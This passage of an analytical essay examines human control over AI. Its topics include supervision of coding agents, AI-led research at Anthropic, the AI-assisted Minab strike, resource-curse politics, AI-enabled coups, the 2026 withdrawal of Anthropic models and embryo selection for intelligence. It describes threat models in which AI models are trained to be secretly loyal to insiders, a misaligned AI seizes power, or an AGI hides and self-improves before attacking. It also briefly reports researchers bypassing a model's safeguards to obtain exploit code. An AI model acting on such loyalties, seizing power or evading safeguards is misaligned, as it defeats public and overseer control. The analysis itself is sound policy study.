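When people interrupted the agent, 32% of the time they were supplying missing technical context or a correction, and only 5% of the time were they changing what they wanted. When the agent stopped on its own, the most common reason (35%) was to offer a choice between approaches it had proposed. Claude sorted these reasons into categories, so the percentages are rough. But people apparently do a fair amount of their steering by choosing from the AI's list, as the directors do.

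Anthropic also looked at about a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. People seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them. That figure was 87% for the simplest tasks but 67% for complex work, so people were supervising least where a mistake would probably be hardest to spot. For now, inattention may do little harm, since only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible. Nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, where people can often undo a bad change. Mistakes would be harder to undo if agents took on more work in medicine or finance.

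### AI that builds AI

Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's amended filing for its stock market listing. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

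They can't be reviewing code the way they used to. Someone who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need 45 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same speed. Presumably they now skim, check samples, or get AI to do much of the reviewing.

Still, the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of who is in charge. An engineer who knows what she wants and has Claude type it has given up very little control. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses a better measure, the share of AI research and development that AI leads. Under human supervision, Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind these figures and may have overstated Claude's role. The increase is more convincing than the exact level, if the models rated both months the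 same way. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures.

The remaining human work includes a lot of judgment about what to try next, and AI is getting better at that too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

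People still seem to make the most important decisions. Globaia, summarising METR's assessment of Anthropic, reports that AI speeds up research mainly by helping researchers. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers see "signs of life". This may soon change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the research from speeding up further over the next year.

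### A final decision every 86 seconds

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes how Maven, an AI-enabled military system from the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

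These explanations could all be partly true, but they have different implications for human control. If the intelligence was out of date, the same strike could have happened in a war planned entirely by people. If people ignored warnings, somebody had the information to prevent the deaths and didn't use it. If people relied too much on AI, they had the right to decide but weren't really deciding. The AI need not have disobeyed anyone in any of these cases, so a perfectly intent-aligned system might have made no difference.

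Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. The Next Web reported this in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that pace alone doesn't show that nobody was thinking. If ten people at a time had shared the decisions equally, each would have had about 14 minutes per target, and with a hundred people, each would have had almost two and a half hours. Planners may also have chosen many of the targets before the war began, which would have given people much longer to study them.

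More time wouldn't necessarily have helped. Suppose a file lists a school as a military building because nobody has updated it. An officer who checks the target against that file will approve the strike whether she has 14 minutes or 14 days. To decide differently, she needs a separate source, such as a recent photograph, and the ability to delay the strike without wrecking the operation or her career. Without these, she takes responsibility for the strike by signing but has very little control over it.

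Armed forces could use Anthropic's method to find out whether officers really check proposed targets, by planting some that are known to be wrong during training exercises. Counting how often officers reject targets wouldn't show this, just as counting rejections didn't for the programmers. If officers caught only a small fraction of the planted targets, a promise that a human makes the final decision would offer little assurance.

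### Because it helps, or because rivals do it

The same amount of delegation to AI is much more worrying when it is hard to stop. Someone who lets an AI run her hobby website can stop whenever she likes, but a company that hands over its research because its rivals have done so is more like Birch's board, and can't stop without falling behind.

Much of the delegation in these records doesn't seem to require competitive pressure. People ask chatbots how to answer a text from their girlfriend, for example, though they don't have to. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that users now hand Claude a whole task more often than they work through it together, and that Anthropic suggests this may be because Claude more often gets things right the first time and users have become more confident in it.

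Anthropic found that the longest stretches Claude Code worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then got somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests the drop may have come partly from people returning from holiday and moving from hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks at work. If so, people gave the agent the most freedom on hobby projects, where they had no competitors. This is weak evidence, though, because the number of users also doubled at about that time, which could explain the drop just as well.

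The best evidence of pressure from rivals comes from AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's listing documents as saying that it will lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop" by getting AI to improve itself. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Companies have to warn investors about serious risks, so Anthropic may be exaggerating the danger. But Anthropic also writes that it would expect its figures on AI-led research to change if developers coordinated on pace, which suggests that some of the delegation depends on what other companies do. Some delegation would surely happen anyway, because Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that delegation speeds up the company's work.

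For most users, the records can't show which of these motives applies. Anthropic reports that business customers who use the automated checker complete about 25% more batches of code changes. A programmer might use it so she can go home early, or she might have to use it because her manager compares her with colleagues who do, and her sessions would look the same either way. In war the two motives are hard to separate even in principle, since choosing targets faster helps a commander largely because there is an enemy.

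A change in competitive pressure would be more informative. If a government required every AI company to keep humans in charge of part of its research, companies that had delegated to AI only to keep up with competitors should welcome the rule, and companies that simply liked the results should object. Researchers could also compare how much the same programmers hand over to AI at work and at home.

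It would also help to know whether people can take work back. Individuals do this on a small scale. In about 7% of interruptions, Claude Code users stopped the agent because they wanted to do the next step themselves. An organisation that has let AI run its purchasing for five years would find it much harder, especially if its staff have left or lost the skill.

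## Which humans would be in control: political arguments and the events of 2026

Intent alignment gives control of an AI to its principals, the people it works for, and most people might never be a principal of any AI powerful enough to matter. A programmer who interrupts her coding agent is usually protecting her own project. But if a president or chief executive directed an obedient AGI, most of the people it affected couldn't interrupt it.

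Until now, even the most powerful people have needed others to work, pay taxes and fight. AGI could meet these needs instead. The reasons the powerful have to look after everyone else might then weaken over decades, or a small group might use AGI to take over a government in a week.

### Rulers who don't need their citizens

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AGI would change governments' incentives in much the way that oil does. Their argument goes roughly like this:

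1. Governments and companies look after people because people bring in money or can threaten their power.
2. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has good reason to pay for schools, roads and fair courts, which make those citizens more productive.
3. Once AGI does the work, the money comes from AI companies and the businesses that use their products.
4. Spending on people then earns nothing, and a government that spends heavily on them may fall behind rivals that don't.
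5. People without income can't bargain, and a state with AI police and soldiers has little to fear from them.
6. Most people therefore live on charity at best.

It doesn't help much that people like to be served by other people. Parents might still want a human teacher, for example, but nobody with money would have an economic reason to fund the school.

Drago and Laine find some support in the history of weapons. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to equip whole armies, so rulers needed far more people to fight for them, and Drago and Laine report that power spread and inequality fell. AI soldiers would presumably concentrate power again, as bronze did, because rulers would need fewer people to fight for them.

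*The Intelligence Curse* takes its main evidence from rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from a resource such as oil. The Democratic Republic of Congo has over $24 trillion of untapped minerals, and an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Norway's oil fund, by contrast, holds more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. One reader objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to show much, which seems right.

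*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares a much more similar pair of countries, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both earned slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each country for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept the oil money.

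Eibl and Hertog think the difference arose because Oman's rulers feared an organised mass movement that wanted to overthrow them, and used welfare to win over its potential supporters. They found the same pattern in worldwide data. In the 15 years after such a threat began, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in oil-rich states that faced one than in oil-rich states that didn't, although the evidence for primary schools was mixed. Separatist movements had no such benefit, and neither did threats to the government in countries without oil.

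So rulers who don't need people's work may still pay for clinics if they fear the public. This is an exception to the intelligence curse, but it might not survive AGI. Eibl and Hertog point out that repression is risky partly because the security forces may defect. Obedient AI forces would remove that risk. Drago and Laine also expect AI surveillance to catch plotters early and cheap drones to defeat uprisings. They add that a ruler who gave in once could always return to repression. Eibl and Hertog, by contrast, expect rulers of oil states to keep welfare programmes, because cutting one gives opponents something to rally around. But that deters a ruler only while opponents are dangerous.

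Even Oman's success gave its people little control. Omani children became far more likely to survive, but their parents still couldn't vote the sultan out. Eibl and Hertog think oil-rich rulers prefer giving out welfare to holding elections because welfare lets them keep making the decisions.

Political scientists also disagree about whether there is a resource curse. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argue that earlier studies mistook lasting differences between countries for effects of oil. They found that producing resources doesn't make democracy less likely, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that many versions of their analysis even suggested a resource blessing. Critics answer that a curse did appear after about 1980, once governments in developing countries had captured oil revenue that used to go to foreign companies. A separate problem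 is that most studies of welfare adjust for national income, which oil itself raises, so they compare oil states with countries that became rich in other ways. Eibl and Hertog cite a few studies that avoid this, and those find that resources help people.

On balance, the evidence supports a tendency that some countries escape, and Drago and Laine agree that democracy is the best way out. They cite a finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. However, it gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and it still needs people to staff its ministries and army. Norway is therefore good evidence that voters can keep control of a windfall while the government needs them, but much weaker evidence that they could do so if it didn't.

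Drago and Laine accept that AI might produce enough wealth to keep everyone comfortable, but they don't trust any arrangement in which people have no power. They would rather developers build technology that keeps people economically useful. Such technology is hard to imagine once AI is better and cheaper than people at everything.

### Seizing power with obedient AI

Tom Davidson doubts that all humans would lose power at once, but he takes very seriously the danger that a few of them could seize it. *AI-enabled coups*, which he co-wrote, argues that anyone seizing power has so far needed the cooperation of many people, and that this need has been one of the main protections against it. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak the plan, and engineers can stop working.

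Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, each with a 2% chance of informing on the others. The chance that nobody informs is about 13%. If AI can replace all but five of the officers, that chance rises to about 90%. After the coup, the new rulers also need people to run the country, and AI could replace them too.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could openly staff the army and civil service with AI that obeys him personally, then ignore the next election. Insiders at an AI company could train models that seem to serve their customers but are secretly loyal to the insiders, and as AI does more of the work of building AI, those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's, and use it to plan, hack and design weapons before others could respond.

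Solving alignment would not stop the president with a loyal army, whose AI is doing exactly what its principal wants. A secretly loyal AI betrays its apparent principal, but its makers would need good alignment techniques to produce one they could rely on. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters today would have to trust their AI to seize power with few people watching it, so a misaligned AI could easily take the power for itself. That risk might make a sensible plotter hesitate, and solving alignment would remove it.

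The plotters' victims may have AI as well, and a parliament with good AI advisers could notice that the army's new software obeys one man. This reply is fairly strong if the AIs are about equally capable, but weaker if one developer gets months ahead while its AI is speeding up its own research. Plotters will also need many soldiers until robots can guard buildings and patrol streets, so the first AGIs would probably be less useful for a coup than later ones.

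### Many owners, and the pressure to act first

Giving many people AGI might prevent a coup, but Seth Herd argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that it could be even more dangerous. He expects the first AGIs to follow orders, because the people who run AI projects like power and because obedience seems easier to train than good values. Unless somebody prevents it, such AGIs will spread, and they will soon be able to improve themselves.

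Sooner or later, an owner may tell an AGI to hide, build its own factories, make itself smarter and attack once it is sure to win. Herd thinks whoever does this first will probably succeed, because causing explosions by surprise is easier than stopping them. Ash and Birch, the rival companies that could agree to pause, could keep their deal because each could punish the other the next year for breaking it. In Herd's scenario, the losing side has no later chance to punish the attacker. He also worries that the worst people have an advantage, because decent people wouldn't start by secretly building a robot army.

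The risk of such an attack depends heavily on the number of owners. If each owner has a 0.1% chance per year of ordering one, nine owners have about a one in six chance of at least one attack in twenty years. A thousand owners have a 63% chance in a single year. These figures assume that owners decide independently, and they include attacks that fail. Herd notes that the world has survived nuclear weapons so far with only nine countries holding them, and he thinks it could survive a handful of governments with superintelligence, though not indefinitely.

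This pressures the first group with AGI to perform what Herd calls a pivotal act, an action that stops anyone else from developing AGI. The group might sabotage rival projects and then monitor everyone to prevent new ones. Herd at first thought this was unlikely, because it could fail or start a nuclear war, and the people in charge might lack the nerve. Two days of discussion changed his mind, and he now expects the first groups to try it even if it is risky.

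A commenter thought that Herd had contradicted himself. If the first attack wins and the attacking AGI's owner can then stop anyone else from building AGI, the attack is a pivotal act, so pivotal acts can't be very difficult. If the owner can't stop new AGIs, the attack hasn't won. Herd agreed that both require the same abilities, but he answered that cautious people would put off using them until somebody worse used them first, and that even a successful pivotal act could be extremely bloody. His argument holds with this reply, but the outcome then depends heavily on who gets AGI first and how long they wait.

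Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the threat of sabotage can deter states from using AI to seek dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for dominance, its rivals would disrupt the project, using anything from covert cyberattacks on training runs to missile strikes on data centres. To keep deterrence stable, they want governments to say in advance how they would escalate, let rivals see into their data centres, and build those centres far from cities.

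Alignment wouldn't reassure rival states. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a state threatens others if it loses control of its AI, but also if it controls a very powerful one. Chinese generals, for example, would probably still feel threatened by an American superintelligence that obeyed the American president perfectly.

The threat of sabotage could itself start a war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that nobody can count AI the way they count missiles, and that a state might not know an enemy had already hacked its systems, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win. Some analysts are less worried. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligent attacker, and others expect spying to keep any advantage from lasting. Rendall and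 colleagues reply that leaders who wrongly fear a first strike may still be quick to attack. They also allow that AGI could reduce the danger, since it might help governments monitor arms agreements and make commitments they can't break.

The nuclear age gives some reason to think leaders can resist this pressure. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. But these are only two cases, and both potential targets were large, visible states.

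Much of the disagreement is about whether an owner can hide an AGI that is improving itself. It would presumably need chips, electricity and factories, and other people's AGIs would be looking for these. If it needs a data centre the size of a town, threats of sabotage could work fairly well, but if it can improve itself in a warehouse, rivals won't know what to sabotage, and Herd's argument becomes much stronger.

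### Two models withdrawn in June

None of the AI systems released in 2026 is AGI, but governments and companies fought over who could release the best of them and who could block a release. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave a few cybersecurity partners Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

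Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic then trained a filter that blocks the technique over 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and computing power for joint research. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Fable came back for everyone the next day, but Mythos only for American organisations the government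 had approved. Most of what outsiders know about the bypass comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making it look minor.

Officials at the Commerce Department made this decision using export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology away from foreigners. The episode is good evidence that a government can get a company to switch off a leading model within hours, even one with hundreds of millions of users. Neither model resisted, but neither was AGI, and switching them off caused little disruption because customers could use Anthropic's other models or a competitor's. The order would have been much harder to give if hospitals had depended on the models.

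The officials had control over Anthropic but not over what AI can do in general. If Anthropic's tests were right, an attacker who lost access to Fable on 12 June could have got the same vulnerability report and code from Kimi.

The administration's motives are also unclear. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that it was continuing a feud with Anthropic and wasn't very frightened of the model. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models without restriction for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then named the company a supply chain risk, which effectively barred defence contractors from using its products, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. Nobody has shown that this quarrel led to the June order. But if officials don't have to give their reasons, the public can't tell an order that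 protects it from one that punishes a company for refusing a government demand. In this quarrel, a private company was also deciding what an elected government may do with AI, which might be welcome in this case but isn't democratic control either.

### A release that OpenAI limited

On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. It said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", but that complying was the best way to get the models to more people, as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports.

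Formally, this was OpenAI's choice. An order that President Trump had signed that month set up a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and described it as voluntary. Just Security explains that the president couldn't lawfully have made it compulsory without authority from Congress. But OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose its two best models overnight. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result an involuntary approval system in practice. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished the framework in August and declined to publish it, so voters couldn't read the rules. The government therefore seems to have had most of the effective control over the release.

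A company might also hold back a model without government pressure, because the model had failed the company's own alignment tests. Its managers would be using the ordinary power of a business over its products. If they held the model back even though doing so helped their rivals, that would be some evidence against the strongest claims about competition.

However, those managers would be reacting to a model that didn't behave as they wanted. If alignment were solved, every model would pass tests like these. A perfectly obedient model could still give its owner too much power, but a company would have much less reason to hold a model back for that, and few companies are likely to test for it.

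### Copies and declarations

Anthropic could withdraw Fable because the model ran on servers it controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot withdraw the model, because anyone with enough hardware can keep a copy. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of strong models, and companies in many countries, including the United States, use these models because they are cheap and easy to adapt.

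In this case the developers gave up control when they published the weights, and thousands of users have since decided for themselves how to use the models. Congress could ban American firms from using them, but neither it nor the Chinese government could recall the copies. That makes it harder for one ruler to monopolise AI, and much harder to stop a dangerous user. Open weights wouldn't necessarily give ordinary people control of AGI, because a person with one computer would be competing with states and companies that can run millions of copies.

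International commitments have been much weaker than a Commerce Department letter. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to work together on the risks of advanced AI. They said developers of advanced AI have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing, but the declaration sets no binding limits. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has repeatedly called for global governance of AI.

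The signatories acted voluntarily, and Guterres can only persuade. Their efforts show that many governments see a shared problem, but they don't require anyone to change their decisions about AI. Binding rules are still possible, since treaties often begin with declarations like these. But that next step usually takes decades, and AI may develop too quickly for that.

### Five ways to keep control broad

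Licensing would replace orders like the one in June with a law. Developers would need permission to release their most powerful models, and officials would have to follow published criteria that a company could challenge in court. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that an administration able to block a developer's revenue can demand almost anything in return for approval. It might first ask for protection against hackers and later for protection against criticism of the president. A leader who wanted AI that was loyal to him personally could make that a condition too, so a strong regulator might cause the concentration of power it was supposed to prevent. This is a serious objection, but the administration had much of this leverage in June without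 a licensing law. Courts and published criteria would probably reduce that leverage, as long as the government still obeyed the courts.

Limits on computing power are attractive because chips are physical objects that officials can count. Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking every shipment of advanced chips and adding features that report each chip's location, mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and rogue states. The limits would have to become much stricter over time. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, a limit of 100,000 chips today would have to fall to about 100 in ten years to block the same ability. A more basic difficulty is that when AI running on chips does most of the work, whoever allocates the chips also allocates most of the political power. A cap that also applied to governments would be fairer, but someone would have to enforce it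 on the government with the most chips.

Lawyers and trustees are fiduciaries, which means they must put their clients' interests ahead of their own. Legislators could impose the same duty on AI. It would then be illegal for a developer to sell an AI adviser that was secretly loyal to the developer, or one that steered users towards whatever made the developer money. This would help ordinary users a good deal. But a fiduciary protects the client, not the people the client might harm, so an AI could fulfil this duty while serving a dictator. The law could instead require AI to be loyal to the public, but someone would have to tell it what the public wants, and the AI would in effect answer to that person.

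Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, much as armies expect soldiers to refuse plainly illegal orders. This would preserve a protection that AI would otherwise remove. It works well when a general with no legal authority tells an AI-run army to arrest the parliament. The case is harder if a president loses an election, a friendly court cancels the result, and he orders the same army to secure the capital while his opponents say the court broke the law. The AI can't avoid taking a side, because if it obeys, the president stays, and if it does nothing, he may well have to go. An AI that settles such disputes has more power than either side, and if its developer can retrain it, the developer has that power. Training AI to refuse is probably still worthwhile, since most would-be dictators would prefer not to depend on an AI's reading of the constitution.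 It works best if several independent bodies have to approve any change to what the AI will refuse.

International agreement could reduce the pressure to act first, which no country can do alone. Herd hopes that the first people with superhuman AGI will declare a worldwide moratorium, use their AGIs to enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits so that other governments accept it. A body that could stop every government from building AGI would need to watch all of them and overpower any that refused, so it would be close to a world government with a monopoly on superintelligence. Governments could instead agree only to inspect one another and sabotage any that cheated, but much of the danger that Rendall and colleagues describe would remain. Either arrangement would divide control among the governments that signed, but their citizens might get none of it, because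 rulers could keep the treaty while using obedient AGIs to stay in power at home.

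## Biological enhancement: how much ability it could add, and how soon

Licences and treaties can change who directs an AGI, but whoever directs it will still think more slowly than it does and understand less of what it is doing. That gap explains much of what went wrong in the earlier examples. The directors of the AI-run company couldn't check the AI's summaries, and doctors who could consult an AI that outperformed them still did worse than the AI alone. Biological enhancement would narrow the gap by raising people's cognitive ability.

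American companies already sell a weak form of biological enhancement. Nobody has yet developed the forms that might make a real difference to someone supervising an AGI, and the first children to benefit from them would take about twenty years to grow up.

### How embryo selection works

People's genomes differ at millions of places, and at most of these a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant. Geneticists compare hundreds of thousands of people to estimate how much higher or lower carriers of each variant tend to score on a trait. Thousands of variants affect intelligence, almost all of them very slightly. A polygenic score adds up the estimated effects of the variants a person carries across the genome. If one variant adds 0.1 IQ points per copy and another subtracts 0.05, someone with two copies of the first and one of the second gains 0.15 points from the two combined.

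Parents who use embryo selection first go through in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The clinic fertilises several eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo, reads their DNA, and transfers the embryo with the best score. How much this helps depends on how much the embryos differ. They are all siblings, and the genetic variance among siblings is only about half of the variance in the population. The average benefit is then

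expected gain = expected maximum of n standard normal draws × the score's standard deviation among siblings

The first term is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve tends to lie above the average. For ten draws it is 1.54 standard deviations. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so if a score explains 10% of the variation in IQ, choosing the best of ten viable embryos gives

1.54 × 15 × √(0.10/2) ≈ 5 points

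That is the average advantage over a child from an embryo picked at random.

### How good the scores are now

The 10% in that example has to hold between siblings, and many scores predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. A score can pick up genetic variants that are merely common in well-off families, which doesn't help parents choose between two embryos from the same family. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that companies therefore need to test their scores on pairs of siblings. According to a magazine article from UC Davis, the latest score for years of education explains about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans but about 5% among siblings.

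Scores for intelligence seem to lose less accuracy between siblings. The highest figure so far comes from a commercial score that its developers tested on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a British research database. Its correlation with results on a short reasoning test was 0.41 among unrelated people and 0.36 between siblings, where it explained about 13% of the variation. But the test has only 13 questions, so luck affects the results a lot, and the gain from choosing embryos depends on how well the score predicts underlying ability. After correcting for luck and adding a sample of American children, the developers' figure between siblings was about 0.45, or 20% of the variation in ability. Putting 20% into the formula gives a gain of about 7 points from ten embryos.

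The developers kept their method secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't check the score's accuracy. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* is much more sceptical. It cites a large study of siblings which found that any such score could explain at most 14% of the variation, which implies a gain of about 6 points from choosing among ten embryos. The 14% isn't corrected for noisy tests, and the commercial score's uncorrected figure is just below it, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

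The Infinitesimal also reports that a person's IQ score changes by 8 points on average when they retake the test after 30 days. A 6-point gain would therefore be hard to detect in one family, although an average gain of that size across many children would still be real. More puzzlingly, some genetic variants seem to be associated with higher ability in the children who carry them but lower ability in the children of parents who carry them. Nobody has a good explanation, and hidden errors in the data may be responsible.

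The formula shows how far selection could go with more embryos or better scores. The last column assumes that genes explain 60% of the variation in IQ and that the score captures all of it:

| Viable embryos | Score explains 10% | Score explains 20% | Score explains 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 points | 3 points | 5 points |
| 5 | 4 points | 6 points | 10 points |
| 10 | 5 points | 7 points | 13 points |
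| 500 | 10 points | 14 points | 25 points |

### What parents would get in practice

Few couples have ten viable embryos. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) gives five as typical for one IVF cycle. The number falls as women get older, and some embryos that look healthy never lead to a birth. Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, using 2016 figures, puts the gain from ten embryos at about 3 points. When Branwen modelled the whole process, including failed implantations and miscarriages, for two groups of real patients, the gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. If the same proportion of the gain remained today, 7 points would fall to between one and two. Younger patients with more eggs should do better.

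Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by the team behind the 2019 study, lists several other losses. People tend to marry partners like themselves, which can leave less variation among their embryos. Parents may also want to select against diabetes or heart disease, and if they give equal weight to intelligence and one unrelated trait, they get about 71% of the possible gain in each. Scores also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the mostly European participants in the original studies. In a sample of American children, the commercial score kept about 66% of its effect among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans.

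Even if embryo selection raises IQ on average, any one family can count on little benefit. In one of Karavani and colleagues' more optimistic examples, average parents who choose among ten embryos can expect a child with an IQ of about 106. But 95% of such children would fall between 88 and 125, and about one in four would be below 100. Karavani and colleagues also looked at 28 large families with grown-up children, and the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them.

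All of these figures come from models or from people who were never selected as embryos. According to Branwen, the first baby from this kind of screening was born in mid-2020, so none of these children has reached adulthood. *Foretelling the Future* (2025), a review of embryo testing, still calls the practice experimental. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (2026) scored real embryos for breast cancer risk. The embryo with the best score typically ranked only 10 to 12 points better than the one a clinic would have chosen by appearance, and the study advises against routine use.

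A small rise in average IQ can have a larger effect on the number of people with very high IQs. About 1 person in 740 has an IQ above 145, and if everyone's expected IQ rose by 7 points, this would become about 1 in 180. But that would require every parent to use IVF. If the parents of only one child in fifty did, the number of people above 145 would rise by only about 6%. A country that wants more scientists might value that increase, but it wouldn't noticeably change how well humans can understand a superintelligence.

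### Repeating selection in the laboratory

Choosing from more embryos helps surprisingly little, because the best of 500 isn't that much better than the best of ten. Repeating the selection works much better. In iterated embryo selection, technicians would turn cells from many donors into eggs and sperm, fertilise the eggs, and pick the embryos with the best scores. They would then turn those embryos into stem cells instead of starting a pregnancy, make new eggs and sperm from them, and select again. If every round added 7 points, seven rounds would add about 50. Later rounds would probably add less as the useful variation ran out. The method therefore needs many donors, so the resulting child might not be closely related to any couple who wanted to raise it.

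Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work on AI alignment, now argues for methods of this kind. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024) describes a version without embryos that relies on meiosis, the cell division that shuffles a person's chromosomes and puts half of them into each egg or sperm. If technicians could make cells go through meiosis in a dish and keep growing afterwards, they could test many cells, combine the best ones and repeat. He estimates that this could raise a cell's polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations in a few months, for roughly $100,000.

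The child's ability would rise by less than the score, because the score predicts ability imperfectly. Benson-Tilsen assumes a correlation of about one third, so raising the score by ten standard deviations would raise IQ by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. The commercial score's developers report a correlation of 0.45, which would make the gain 67 points.

The main bottleneck, according to Benson-Tilsen, is that cells kept in a dish for months have the wrong chemical marks on their DNA. In a sperm or egg, these marks help determine which genes an embryo switches on, so a baby from a cell with the wrong marks might not develop normally, or at all. Benson-Tilsen doesn't claim that anyone has solved this problem. Scientists have made eggs from mouse stem cells and have made some progress with human cells, but the whole cycle needs every step to work reliably in humans, many times over.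 Branwen thought this might take decades.

### Editing genes

With gene editing, a couple wouldn't have to rely on chance for good variants. A tool such as CRISPR cuts DNA at a chosen place, and the cell's repair can change the sequence there. This is promising for diseases caused by one faulty gene. Raising intelligence is much harder because each change has such a small effect. If every successful edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a 50-point gain would take 250 edits, and Branwen thought editing tools could make only a few different edits at a time. Each edit also risks damage elsewhere in the genome.

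Editing embryos also requires better knowledge of which variants affect intelligence than selecting them does. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so a variant can predict intelligence just because it is usually inherited with a nearby variant that affects it. Selecting an embryo brings both variants together, but editing only the one that predicts intelligence changes nothing useful. Editing stem cells instead of embryos would avoid part of the problem, because each batch could be checked for errors and only the good cells kept. But this brings back the difficulty of turning a laboratory cell into a healthy baby.

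In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Companies have recently returned to embryo editing. In *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, Stein (2026) reports on Origin Genomics, a New York company that is testing its technology on cells and wants to show that repairing disease genes in embryos would do more good than harm. This work is still far from making hundreds of changes to a healthy embryo to raise its intelligence.

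### Enhancing adults

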